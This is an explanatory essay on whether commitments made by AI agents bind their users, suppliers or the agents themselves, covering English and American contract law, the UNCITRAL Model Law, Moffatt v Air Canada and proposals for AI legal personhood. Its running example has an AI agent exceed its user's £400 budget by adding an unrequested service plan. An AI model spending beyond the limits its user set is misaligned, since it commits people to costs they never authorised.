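# When commitments made by AI agents on a user's behalf should bind anyone

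## What makes an agreement legally binding?

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Most agreements are not contracts. If someone promises to feed a friend's cat and forgets, the friend cannot sue. In English law, and in many of the systems that grew out of it, one requirement for a contract is that the parties meant to take on legal obligations, which lawyers call the intention to create legal relations. This requirement is somewhat harder to apply to agreements made by AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps, such as negotiating or paying, without a person approving each one, so it can agree to terms that the person it acts for has never seen.

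Suppose Mara is a user, meaning a person or business for whom an AI agent acts. She tells her agent to replace her washing machine for up to £400 and to find someone to walk her dog. The agent buys a machine for £389 and a 36-month service plan at £15 a month, which adds £540, for a total of £929. It also gets a neighbour to agree to walk the dog in return for the promise of a lift to the airport.

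Suppose Mara had done all of this herself, without the software. She chose the machine, ticked the box for the plan and agreed over the garden fence to give her neighbour a lift. If she later stops paying for the plan, and any statutory right to cancel has run out, the company that sold it can sue her for the money. If she oversleeps on the morning of the flight and the neighbour has to take a taxi, an English judge would very probably dismiss the neighbour's claim, even though the neighbour walked the dog as agreed and the taxi may well have cost more than a month of the plan. Why would the court treat the two promises so differently?

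### Offer, acceptance and consideration

A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and an exchange, but these alone do not make an agreement legally binding. One party offers terms it is ready to be held to, and the other accepts them. When Mara orders a machine from an online shop, her order usually counts as the offer, and the shop accepts it by confirming the order or dispatching the machine. Each side must also give or promise something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. In the Court of Appeal's *Balfour v. Balfour* (1919), Lord Justice Atkin repeated the standard definition of consideration as a benefit to one party, or some "forbearance, detriment, loss or responsibility" on the part of the other. Judges do not ask whether the exchange was fair.

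The lift meets these requirements about as well as the washing machine does. The neighbour proposed something, Mara said yes, and each took on a chore for the other's benefit. They didn't need to write anything down, because English law requires writing for only a few kinds of contract, such as sales of land. A court will not enforce a promise too vague to apply, and their terms may be a little loose about how many walks and which flight. But even if they had fixed every detail, the neighbour's claim would probably still fail, because the agreement lacks the intention to create legal relations.

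### Intention, judged from outside

English judges decide what a party intended by what its words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person in the other party's position. They use this objective test because nobody can inspect an intention directly, and a person who wants to get out of a deal has an incentive to say they never meant it. In the 1890s, for example, the makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza while using their product as directed. They later argued that the offer was advertising talk. But the company had also stated in the advertisement that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity, and the court held that a reader would take the offer as a serious promise.

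In *Plate v. Durst* (1896), an American case from the same decade, a man in West Virginia had promised his servant $1,000 and a diamond ring if she stayed for ten years. She stayed, and he said he had been joking. The court found that there was a contract, because where someone gives years of service in reliance on a promise, "the law will also take the joker at his word". A private reservation doesn't prevent a contract if the other side had no way of knowing about it. But the test requires words or conduct to interpret, and lawyers dispute whether software output can show anyone's intention.

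Words and conduct often don't show whether people intended a legal commitment, since people at a shop counter or a kitchen table rarely mention courts. So English judges start from a presumption, an assumption that stands until evidence displaces it. They presume that the parties to commercial dealings intended legal relations and that the parties to social and domestic dealings did not. These presumptions affect who has to prove what. The neighbour would have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that a reasonable person would have understood the lift as a legal commitment. The company selling the service plan would not have to prove anything about intention, because Mara would have to prove that it was missing. Some writers confine the domestic presumption to families and say that judges start with no presumption between friends or neighbours. That would help Mara's neighbour only a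 little, because a person who claims that a contract exists has to prove it anyway.

### The Balfours and the Merritts

The domestic presumption goes back to a dispute over a husband's promise to pay his wife £30 a month. Mr Balfour worked for the government of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and came to England on leave with his wife in 1915. When he returned in August 1916, she stayed behind on her doctor's advice. Before he left, they went through the figures together, and he promised her £30 a month until she rejoined him. He later wrote to suggest that they remain apart. She sued for the allowance and won at first before Mr Justice Sargant, who reasoned that a husband already had a duty to support his wife and that this couple had agreed on how much.

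The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, but its three judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Duke thought that Mrs Balfour had given no consideration. Her lawyers argued that she had given up the right to buy what she needed on her husband's credit, but Duke thought he could withdraw that permission whenever he liked, so she had given up nothing she was entitled to. Lord Justice Warrington also found no bargain on her side, and he thought it absurd to invent one that would have held them both to £30 however ill she became or however poor he became. In his view, the husband was "bound in honour" to pay for as long as he could, but not legally bound.

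Atkin's judgment is the one that later lawyers remember. He accepted that a husband and wife may exchange promises that would count as consideration between other people, but held that they make no contract because they "did not intend that they should be attended by legal consequences". He compared such arrangements to two people agreeing to take a walk together. He also warned that the country would need a hundred times as many small courts if spouses could sue over housekeeping agreements, and he described the home as a place where "the King's writ does not seek to run". These last two remarks give reasons to refuse enforcement whatever the Balfours intended, and critics have long complained that the presumption is a policy about family life presented as a finding of fact.

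Half a century later the same court enforced a promise between spouses in *Merritt v Merritt* (1970). Mr Merritt had left his wife, and in May 1966 he agreed to pay her £40 a month, from which she would pay off the remaining mortgage on their house, about £180. At her insistence, he also signed a written promise to transfer the house to her once she had paid off the mortgage. She paid it off, but he then cut the monthly payment to £25 and refused to transfer the house.

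His lawyers relied on the Balfour decision, but Lord Denning rejected the argument. The Balfours had been living together on good terms when they made their arrangement, whereas couples who are separating "bargain keenly. They do not rely on honourable understandings." Denning also stated the objective test in a form that later courts could use easily. He said that judges look at the parties' situation, not into their minds, and ask: "would reasonable people regard the agreements as intended to be binding?"

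The signed note and the definite terms both helped Mrs Merritt. In *Gould v Gould*, decided the year before, a husband who had left his wife promised her a weekly sum "so long as he could manage it", and most of the judges thought those words too uncertain for a binding promise. But Denning rested the Merritt decision mainly on the state of the marriage, so the presumption depends less on the legal relationship between two people than on whether they were dealing on trust at the time. Mara and her neighbour, chatting over a fence about dogs and flights, look much more like the Balfours in August 1916 than the Merritts in the car.

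### Business dealings and honour clauses

Businesses can also make agreements that rest on trust rather than law, but they have to say so. The leading case is *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, which reached the House of Lords in 1924. Rose and Frank was the only US distributor of carbon paper from the English firm J. R. Crompton & Bros. In 1913 the firms signed a document on how they would trade in the years ahead. In an unusual clause, they stated that the document was not "a formal or legal agreement", that no court in England or the United States would have jurisdiction over it, and that the parties "honourably pledge themselves" to carry it out in a spirit of loyalty and cooperation. The relationship broke down, Crompton refused to fill some orders, and Rose and Frank sued.

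The trial judge, Mr Justice Bailhache, held that the clause contradicted everything else in the document and offended public policy, so he ignored it and found a contract. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Scrutton set out the two presumptions much as lawyers state them today. Judges readily infer that people do not intend family and social arrangements to be legally binding, and ordinarily infer that they do intend business agreements to be. But the parties can also state their intention expressly, as they had in this case. Atkin, who sat in this case too, saw nothing absurd in merchants relying on "obligations of either honour or self-interest, or perhaps both".

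The House of Lords also found that the 1913 document was a matter of honour and had no legal force, but it held that each order accepted under the document was an enforceable contract of sale. Early in 1919 Rose and Frank had sent in 32 orders, for 350 cases of paper, and Cromptons had replied that the orders would have their "best attention". Atkin, dissenting on this point in the Court of Appeal, had read that as the phrase merchants ordinarily use to accept an order, and the Lords agreed with him.

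Other cases show how plainly a business must say that it does not intend to be legally bound. In *Jones v Vernons Pools* (1938), a man who said he had posted a winning football coupon lost because the coupon stated that the whole arrangement was "binding in honour only". In *Edwards v Skyways* (1964), an airline promised a redundant pilot an "ex gratia" payment, meaning one made as a favour, and later refused to pay. The court held that the phrase did not rebut the presumption, and the pilot won.

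The presumption also does not cover every remark one businessman makes to another. In *Blue v Ashley* (2017), a consultant sued the owner of the retailer Sports Direct, who had said over drinks in a London pub that he would pay the consultant £15 million if the company's share price reached £8. The price did reach £8, but the judge held that no reasonable person present would have taken the offer seriously.

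Mara bought her machine and service plan from a company on its ordinary terms, which had no honour clause, and no drinking was involved. If she had made the purchase in person, she would have no good argument that she did not intend to be legally bound.

### Other legal systems

English law gives intention unusual formal weight, and not all other common-law countries follow it. Australian courts no longer presume that people making domestic arrangements don't intend to be legally bound, according to Australian Contract Law's case summary, *Balfour v Balfour*. They look at the facts of each case instead.

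American law goes further. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of contract law, a person who sues on a promise does not have to prove that anyone intended it to be legally binding. An exchange of promises is normally enough. But the parties can prevent a contract by making it clear that they do not want legal consequences, so an honour clause like the one Rose and Frank signed could work there too. Mara's neighbour bargained for the lift and would not have to prove an intention to be legally bound. That may help very little, though, because the *Restatement* also recognises that people do not normally understand social engagements and family arrangements as creating legal duties, and it takes something out of the ordinary to turn one into a contract.

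Civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, begin from the will of the parties. The French civil code defines a contract as an agreement of wills meant to create, change, transfer or end obligations. In German law, a contract consists of two matching declarations of will, which are statements showing that a person wants a particular legal result. The idea owes much to the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny. Even so, courts mostly do not inquire into what people really thought. Under the German civil code, a declaration stands even if the person who made it secretly did not want what they declared, unless the other side knew. German judges also separate contracts from favours by asking how the recipient could reasonably have understood the promise, and on that approach the lift to the airport would probably be a favour. The starting point still matters for software,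 because courts that look for a declaration of will have to decide whose will an automated message declares.

### AI agents in commerce

Mara's assistant is close to what companies already sell. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). It reached the UK in November. Adults there can ask it to look for a gift and close the app while it compares options, but it must get their approval before each purchase, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a card (GeekRadar, 2026, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*). OpenAI's Wallet, also new in November, lets an agent pay and complete a transaction within limits the customer has set (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). A Muse user who approves a washing machine at the checkout has at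 least had a chance to notice a service plan, while a user who has only set a limit may not find out about it until they read their bank statement.

The amounts AI agents spend are small so far. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payment company, recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier. The agents also make many poor choices. Wahba writes that when Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

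The counterparty, meaning the person or business on the other side of a commitment, may also use an AI agent. In a British trial in November 2026, an AI agent took an order for nine small pizzas and requested payment straight from the customer's bank account. Neely (2026), in *The first agent payment was a pizza*, points out that this agent belonged to the seller, Papa Johns. Another company, the supplier, usually provides each agent to its user, as Meta does with Muse.

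### Agents in law

In the law of agency, an agent is someone who can make contracts on behalf of another person, the principal. If Mara had sent her brother to buy the washing machine, she would be the principal and he would be her agent. A contract he made within his authority would be between Mara and the shop, so her brother would not normally owe the price or be able to claim the machine.

Whether Mara is bound then depends on what her brother had authority to do. Actual authority is the permission the principal has given, and it can be express or implied. Mara's instruction to spend up to £400 on a machine is express. Permission is implied when someone asks for a job to be done, because they are taken to allow the ordinary steps involved, so Mara need not tell her brother that he may choose a delivery slot. Actual authority is between Mara and her brother, and the shop may know nothing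 about it.

Shops cannot check what every customer has privately agreed with the person they are buying for, so the law also recognises apparent authority, which a counterparty reasonably infers from what the principal has said or done. Suppose that Mara has sent her brother to a shop for years and has always paid for whatever he ordered. One day she privately tells him to spend no more than £400, and he spends £600. The shop can probably hold her to the price, because her conduct led it to believe that he could buy what he liked and it had no reason to suspect a limit. The impression has to come from the principal. If the brother walks into a shop that has never heard of Mara and says that she will pay for anything, his word alone gives him no apparent authority. Mara would owe the shop nothing unless she accepted the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The shop could sue the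 brother instead for claiming a permission that he did not have.

These rules developed around human agents, who can agree to act for someone and can pay damages if they exceed their authority. Mara's assistant can do neither. English law does not treat software as a person, and calling the assistant an "agent" does not make it one in the legal sense.

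## Does the law tie an AI agent's acts to its user, its supplier or the agent itself?

When Mara's assistant orders a washing machine for £389, the shop receives an order with her address and card details on it. Mara did not write the order and may never have seen it. If she refuses to pay, the shop has to show whose order it was. It could be Mara's, because the assistant was working for her, or it could belong to the assistant's supplier, which probably runs the assistant on its own computers. It could also be the assistant's own. Lawyers call this a question of attribution, which means treating an act by software as the act of a particular person.

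Whether an act is attributed to someone and whether it binds them are separate questions. Suppose Mara emails the shop herself to ask whether the machine fits under a worktop. The email is her act, but it doesn't commit her to anything because she hasn't offered to buy. A message from her assistant can likewise be attributed to her without binding her. A court that treats the order as Mara's must still apply the ordinary rules on offer and acceptance, intention, mistake and consumer rights to decide whether she owes £389.

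### American law since 1999

By the 1990s, manufacturers' and retailers' computers were already reordering stock from each other, and lawyers worried that a court might find no contract because no human had agreed to one. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for US states to adopt, addressed that worry in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A person can also contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button she knows will complete an order. Every state has adopted the act except New York, which has its own statute on electronic signatures.

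Under the act, an electronic agent is a computer program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to a message without an individual reviewing it. Mara's assistant fits that definition as well as a stock-control program does. In their official comments, the drafters wrote that software might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" within the act's useful life, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. But they assumed that an electronic agent is a tool, and that a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

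Under section 9, a court attributes an electronic message or signature to whoever actually sent or signed it, including someone who did so through another person or a machine. The comments treat an emailed purchase order as the buyer's if she types her name at the end of it, or if an employee does so with her permission. An order is also hers if her computer sends it in her name because she programmed it to order goods when stock runs low. Under section 9, the legal effect of these orders depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and the rest of the law.

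The stock-ordering computer is the closest of these examples to Mara's assistant, but still not very close. Its owner could work out in advance what it would do, because he or she had chosen a rule, such as ordering 100 boxes whenever fewer than 20 remain. Mara chose a budget and an aim, and the assistant picked the shop, the model and the terms. Given the drafters' comment about tools, a judge would probably still call the order hers, but would be stretching an example the drafters wrote with much simpler software in mind.

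In 2000, Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), which covers transactions that affect interstate or foreign commerce. A state can largely displace it by adopting the official text of UETA. Under E-SIGN, a court may not deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is attributable, so a judge must look to other law.

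Under either statute, a judge may not reject a deal merely because software made it, but can still reject it because the terms are too vague, because the seller lied, or for any other reason that would defeat a contract between two people.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no legal force until a country's legislature enacts it. That December the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider the Model Law. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a *Guide to Enactment*, which explains what the drafters meant and, often, what they chose to leave out.

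Article 5 of the UNCITRAL Model Law has much the same effect as section 14 of UETA. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. An earlier version of this rule appeared in a 2005 UNCITRAL convention, which was in force in 18 states when UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law. The new text expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, meaning software that can produce different outputs from the same input, so it applies to assistants built on AI models as well as to simple reordering programs. It also covers consumer purchases, but consumer protection law takes precedence. The European Law Institute has drafted separate rules for consumers who buy through digital assistants.

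Under article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act it was, the court follows it. An online marketplace might have a rule that any order from a customer's account counts as the customer's order. If Mara and the shop have both accepted the marketplace's rules, the order is hers. If the parties have not agreed on a procedure, the act belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court may not refuse to attribute the order to Mara solely because the outcome was unexpected, so she could not disown it just by showing that she did not expect the assistant to pick that machine. Countries that want to soften this rule can enact an optional article 8, which lets users avoid being bound by some unexpected acts.

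UNCITRAL attributes an automated system's acts to the person who uses it rather than the one who operates it. It wrote its earlier texts on the assumption that a business programmed or ran its own ordering computer, or had someone do so on its behalf. Users now often rely on a system that another company runs, and they have limited control over how it works. If the law attributed each act to the operator, Meta, which supplies Muse, might be treated as the buyer of the washing machines that Muse orders for its users. UNCITRAL explains that the user does not have to know about each step the software takes, and that the court does not have to find out what was in the user's mind.

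In a disputed case, the court looks for the person with the strongest link to the act. The guide gives five factors that may help:

- who deployed the system
- how much control each person had over the system's operating limits and over the act itself
- who benefited from the act
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- what is customary in the trade or between these parties

Most of these point to Mara. She set the assistant to work, and the washing machine will go in her kitchen. People often buy washing machines for their own homes, but a software company rarely has reason to buy one for someone else's. Control is more evenly split. Mara set the £400 limit, but the supplier may have decided which shops the assistant can search and how it weighs price against reliability.

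The supplier might be the buyer if, for example, it had promised a retailer 1,000 sales a month and the assistant placed an order when Mara had only asked it to compare prices. The supplier would have controlled the act and gained from it, so a court could reasonably find that the supplier was using the system to buy. UNCITRAL does not rank the five factors, and it is hard to predict how much a supplier would have to do before a court treated the order as its own.

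Article 7 also does not change the law of agency. If Mara's brother uses the assistant to buy a machine for her, the order is his act under article 7, and agency law then decides whether it binds her. Whether software can be an "agent" in that sense is a separate question. The drafters saw automated systems as tools with no will of their own, and they avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so that nobody would read the text as implying otherwise. They also kept attribution separate from liability, so if Mara has to pay for an order that the assistant got wrong, the Model Law does not stop her from claiming the money back from the supplier.

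No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's overview of which countries have enacted each of its model laws, issued on 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026), has no column for this one. Its annual report (UNCITRAL, 2026) lists six enactments during 2025, all of older laws on electronic commerce, electronic transferable records and cross-border insolvency. Widespread enactment can take decades. More than 90 states have enacted the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which UNCITRAL adopted in 1996.

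Some work is under way to speed this up. In 2025 the Commonwealth Secretariat published a model statute meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In May 2026 the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) circulated a draft that would merge UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce into one. The draft repeats the rules on validity and attribution, and the secretariat suggested that the attribution rule could also apply outside contracts. UNCITRAL announced that the Commission decided in July on further work on both the merger and automated contracting. Until countries act, businesses that trade across borders must deal with a different solution in each country, which Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, regards as an obstacle to using AI in international trade.

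English law has no equivalent of section 14. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 2021 that existing contract law could cope with agreements that software forms or performs. An English judge would probably treat the washing machine order as Mara's, but would have to reach that conclusion from general principles.

### Air Canada's chatbot

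The best-known ruling on whether software can be responsible for its own statements came from a small-claims tribunal in Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The website's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the discount within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

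Moffatt claimed about C$880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it. In February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

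In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, or civil wrong, that does not depend on a contract. He did not decide that a company must honour what its chatbot promises, though people often cite the case for that idea. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Rivers thought the reliance was reasonable because a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another.

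If the chatbot's statement had been a term of the contract, Moffatt could have enforced it however careful the airline had been, but in negligence an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have escaped liability for the same wrong answer. Air Canada did try to rely on the terms of its contract with passengers, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so Rivers had little to say about them. Other courts do not have to follow the tribunal's decisions, but its rejection of Air Canada's argument about the chatbot is still persuasive because it does not depend on the law of negligence. It makes much more sense to attribute what software tells customers to the company that provides it than to the software itself. But the case concerned a business's own chatbot, so the tribunal had no reason to consider a consumer whose AI assistant agrees to something with a stranger.

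### Amazon and the shopping browser

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity raised the question of whether an AI agent's acts are its user's or its supplier's. Perplexity supplies Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, and in November 2025 it sued. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. The claim could succeed only if Perplexity itself was accessing Amazon's computers.

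*Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016) gave Amazon some reason for confidence. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company had broken the same statute by continuing to access Facebook accounts with the users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided, but the Ninth Circuit set it aside on 4 August. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on the evidence so far, the judges held that users who instruct the agent are the ones accessing Amazon's computers.

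This looks like good support for tying the assistant's acts to Mara, but it does not settle who is bound by a purchase. The hacking statute is about who gets into a computer, which may have nothing to do with who made a contract. If a friend drives Mara to a shop that has banned the friend, a court can decide whether the friend trespassed without deciding who bought the washing machine. Amazon sued over the way the orders reached it, not over unpaid orders.

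The ruling is also provisional. At the injunction stage, judges use limited evidence to estimate who is likely to win. Setting an injunction aside does not decide the lawsuit, and fuller evidence about how Comet works, such as how much of the browsing happens on Perplexity's own servers, could still change the answer.

The decision may have a downside for users. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, Perplexity has a defence, but the user may have broken Amazon's conditions of use.

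In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Legal 500 thinks it rests on a similar premise, that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. The supplier would have its own duties, such as asking consumers on first use which purchases they want to confirm, but it would not become the buyer. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

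### Making the AI agent itself a party

An AI agent would need legal personality, the capacity to have rights and duties in law, before a contract could bind it instead of the people around it. The law already gives legal personality to companies, which can own property, make contracts and go to court even though they cannot think or sign their names. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether a program could serve as a trustee and suggested that insurance could cover its mistakes. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused.

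Supporters of making the agent a legal person point to the gap between what the user asks for and what the software does. If Mara only sets a budget, and the assistant negotiates terms she would never have thought of, calling those terms her act is somewhat artificial. The counterparty may not even know who she is. If the agent were a legal person with a registered name and its own money, the counterparty would know whom to sue, and Mara would risk only what she had put in. In 1996, the American lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a related scheme, in which a registry would certify programs, charge a premium based on their risk, and pay for the harm they did.

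A company run by software would need less new law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for a version of this, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. An AI agent would manage the company's daily business inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial, and the company would sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. "The answer is to wrap AI in legal form," they wrote, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). John Nay runs Norm Ai, a legal AI company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay's firm is building it.

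A state committee proposed the legislation in June 2026, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, and legislators will probably not take it up before 2027.

Existing company law may already give AI agents some room to run companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall Nay's 2023 argument that several states have no clear rule to stop an AI agent from running a company by itself. Patibanda-Sanchez sounded more cautious in January 2026, when GovTech reported her view that AI probably could not start a limited liability company, because the process has "human touches" built in. Both may be right, because Shawn Bayern, another law professor, has described how a person could set up such a company, write an agreement that makes it do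 whatever a program decides, and then resign.

Even in an AIC, the company, not the software, would be the party to the contract. The software would manage the company, roughly as a human director does. Article 7 of the Model Law could handle this unchanged, because the company is the person that uses the system. So Delaware's plan would give the counterparty a new kind of user to sue, but it would not make an assistant like Mara's liable for anything.

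The main problem with making an AI agent a legal person is that it owns nothing, so a shop that won a judgment against Mara's assistant would collect nothing. Someone would have to give the assistant assets or pay for its insurance, and in practice that means Mara or the supplier. An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019 similarly warned that setting aside a fund for an electronic person would amount to a cap on liability, and that creditors would then try to sue the people behind it anyway. The question is then how much the user should stand to lose, and a legislature can limit that without creating a new kind of person.

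Roman law had a limit of this sort. Enslaved people had no legal personality, but an owner could let an enslaved person trade with a fund called a *peculium*. Anyone who dealt with that person could sue the owner up to the value of the fund. Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, has suggested a digital version for robots and software. Mara's £400 could work as such a fund. That would protect her, but the shop would bear any shortfall and would want a way to check the balance before sending out a machine.

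*Of, for, and by the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) also warned that people would use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. A business could let its agent place large orders in a volatile market, keep the profitable ones and leave sellers to sue a program with no assets over the rest. Air Canada tried something similar in a dispute over less than C$1,000. The law tolerates the same risk with ordinary companies, but they usually appear on a public register. A bank that lends to a company can also ask its owners for a personal guarantee, which a shop would not do when selling a £389 washing machine.

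If the law made an AI agent a legal person, it would be hard to define what that person was. The same model may be running for millions of users at once, the supplier may replace it overnight, and a user can delete an assistant along with its history. A register could give each agent a fixed identity, but somebody would have to keep the entry accurate and answer for any errors.

These objections seem strong enough to rule out legal personality for an assistant like Mara's. They are weaker for a company that has real funds and trades with businesses that know what they are dealing with, so Delaware's trial may be worth running. Legislators elsewhere have mostly opposed legal personality for AI. The European Parliament said in 2020 that AI systems have no legal personality, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against recognising it.

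### Attribution without intention

If the order is Mara's act, she can't escape it just because no person reviewed it, but she can still argue that she never intended to be bound by these terms. Article 5 and section 14 do not defeat that argument, because they remove an objection to the contract without supplying the intention that a contract may need. UETA's drafters wrote in their official comment to section 14 that the required intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Judges often consider such comments, but they are not part of the statute.

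UNCITRAL's working group came close to writing a similar idea into the Model Law. Under one suggestion, a system's design and the circumstances in which a person put it into operation could show that person's state of mind. According to UNCITRAL, the drafters left this out partly because legal requirements vary so much, and they decided that judges should work out what matters in each case. The suggestion would work well for a retailer that programmed its own ordering system. Mara did not design her assistant, so a judge who followed the suggestion would have little evidence beyond her short instruction and the fact that she set the assistant to work.

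## Whose intention counts when no person read the deal?

Suppose two language models exchange messages. One offers to supply 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and the other accepts. Someone who read the messages would probably think two traders had agreed on the goods, quantity and price. But nobody set up either model to trade, and no person meant to buy or sell widgets.

James Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, asks whether the law should enforce agreements that no person read. His "zombies" are language models that could pass for people without having any thoughts or wishes. Judges normally apply the objective test to words that a person chose, so they rarely have to decide whether the test applies to words that no person chose.

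### Toomey's argument

Under the strong version of the objective theory, only outward signs matter. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs", whether or not the parties meant the same thing. The widget messages are two sets of signs that agree, so a court that took Holmes literally would have to enforce them. David Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, a summary and critique of the paper, quotes Toomey's opinion that this result is "rather profoundly out to lunch".

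Toomey rejects it for two reasons. The first is that the messages may not mean anything. Some philosophers think meaning is whatever a speaker is trying to communicate, and a language model, in Toomey's view, isn't trying to communicate anything. Others think a sentence has a literal meaning whoever produces it, but even they accept that words need an intentional source to count as communication. For example, if clouds happened to form the words of an offer, nobody could accept it.

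His other reason is that enforcement would serve no purpose. Lawyers justify enforcing contracts by saying that it respects people's choices, protects those who relied on a promise, supports relationships or helps markets work. All of these depend on what people want, believe or expect, and neither model loses anything if the widgets never arrive.

Toomey concludes that the strong theory must be wrong, because it would enforce agreements that nobody has any reason to enforce. He keeps the objective test but treats it as a rule of evidence. In his view, judges look at words and conduct because these are the best available guide to what people meant.

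A defender of the strong theory has a fairly good answer, that a contract also needs parties. A court could dismiss the widget claim without asking about anyone's thoughts, because the messages don't belong to anyone who could owe money or deliver goods. The example then proves less than Toomey wants. Some writers have taken the opposite view, including Linarelli (2019), who suggested in *Artificial general intelligence and contract* that sufficiently general AI could turn a rule about how to prove a contract into a rule about who can make one.

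### The farm on the back of a restaurant bill

American law students usually learn the objective theory from *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a decision of the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. One night in December 1952, W. O. Lucy took a partly filled bottle of whiskey into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant and asked about Zehmer's 471.6-acre farm. Lucy bet that Zehmer wouldn't take $50,000 for it. After they argued about whether Lucy had the money, Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife agreed to sell. She signed it after he told her quietly that he was only needling Lucy. Lucy pocketed the paper and offered $5 to seal the deal. Zehmer said that was when he realised Lucy was serious.

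Zehmer testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and that the deal was a bluff. The judges doubted this. The men had discussed the sale for at least forty minutes, Zehmer had rewritten the note so that his wife could sign too, and they had provided for a title check. But the judges added that a secret joke would have made no difference, because the "mental assent of the parties is not requisite" for a contract. They ordered the Zehmers to sell.

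That sounds like the strong theory, but the court also examined what Lucy thought. The next day, he had arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and he had then hired a lawyer to examine the title. The court found that Lucy believed the sale was serious and had good reason to. On Hoffman's reading, the person who sues must show both, so Lucy would have lost if he had known that Zehmer was joking. Hoffman also teaches his students to doubt that Lucy believed it, since Lucy brought whiskey and a witness, hurried to formalise the deal and felt the need to offer $5.

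Lawrence Solan's *Contract as Agreement* (2007) uses cases like these to develop the evidentiary reading that Toomey adopts. It varies three facts: whether a reasonable person would infer a promise, whether the speaker intended one, and whether the listener thought there was one. This gives eight combinations, and a test that looks only at the first fact gets three of them wrong. If both people think they have a deal, courts enforce it even when a stranger would have missed it. An American judge said that two traders may use the words "one Caterpillar D9G tractor" to mean 500 railway cars of watermelons, if both mean that. If neither thinks there is a deal, as when a law professor offers to sell her car to a student to illustrate a point, courts don't impose one. A listener who never understood that the speaker was making a promise cannot enforce it as part of a bargain.

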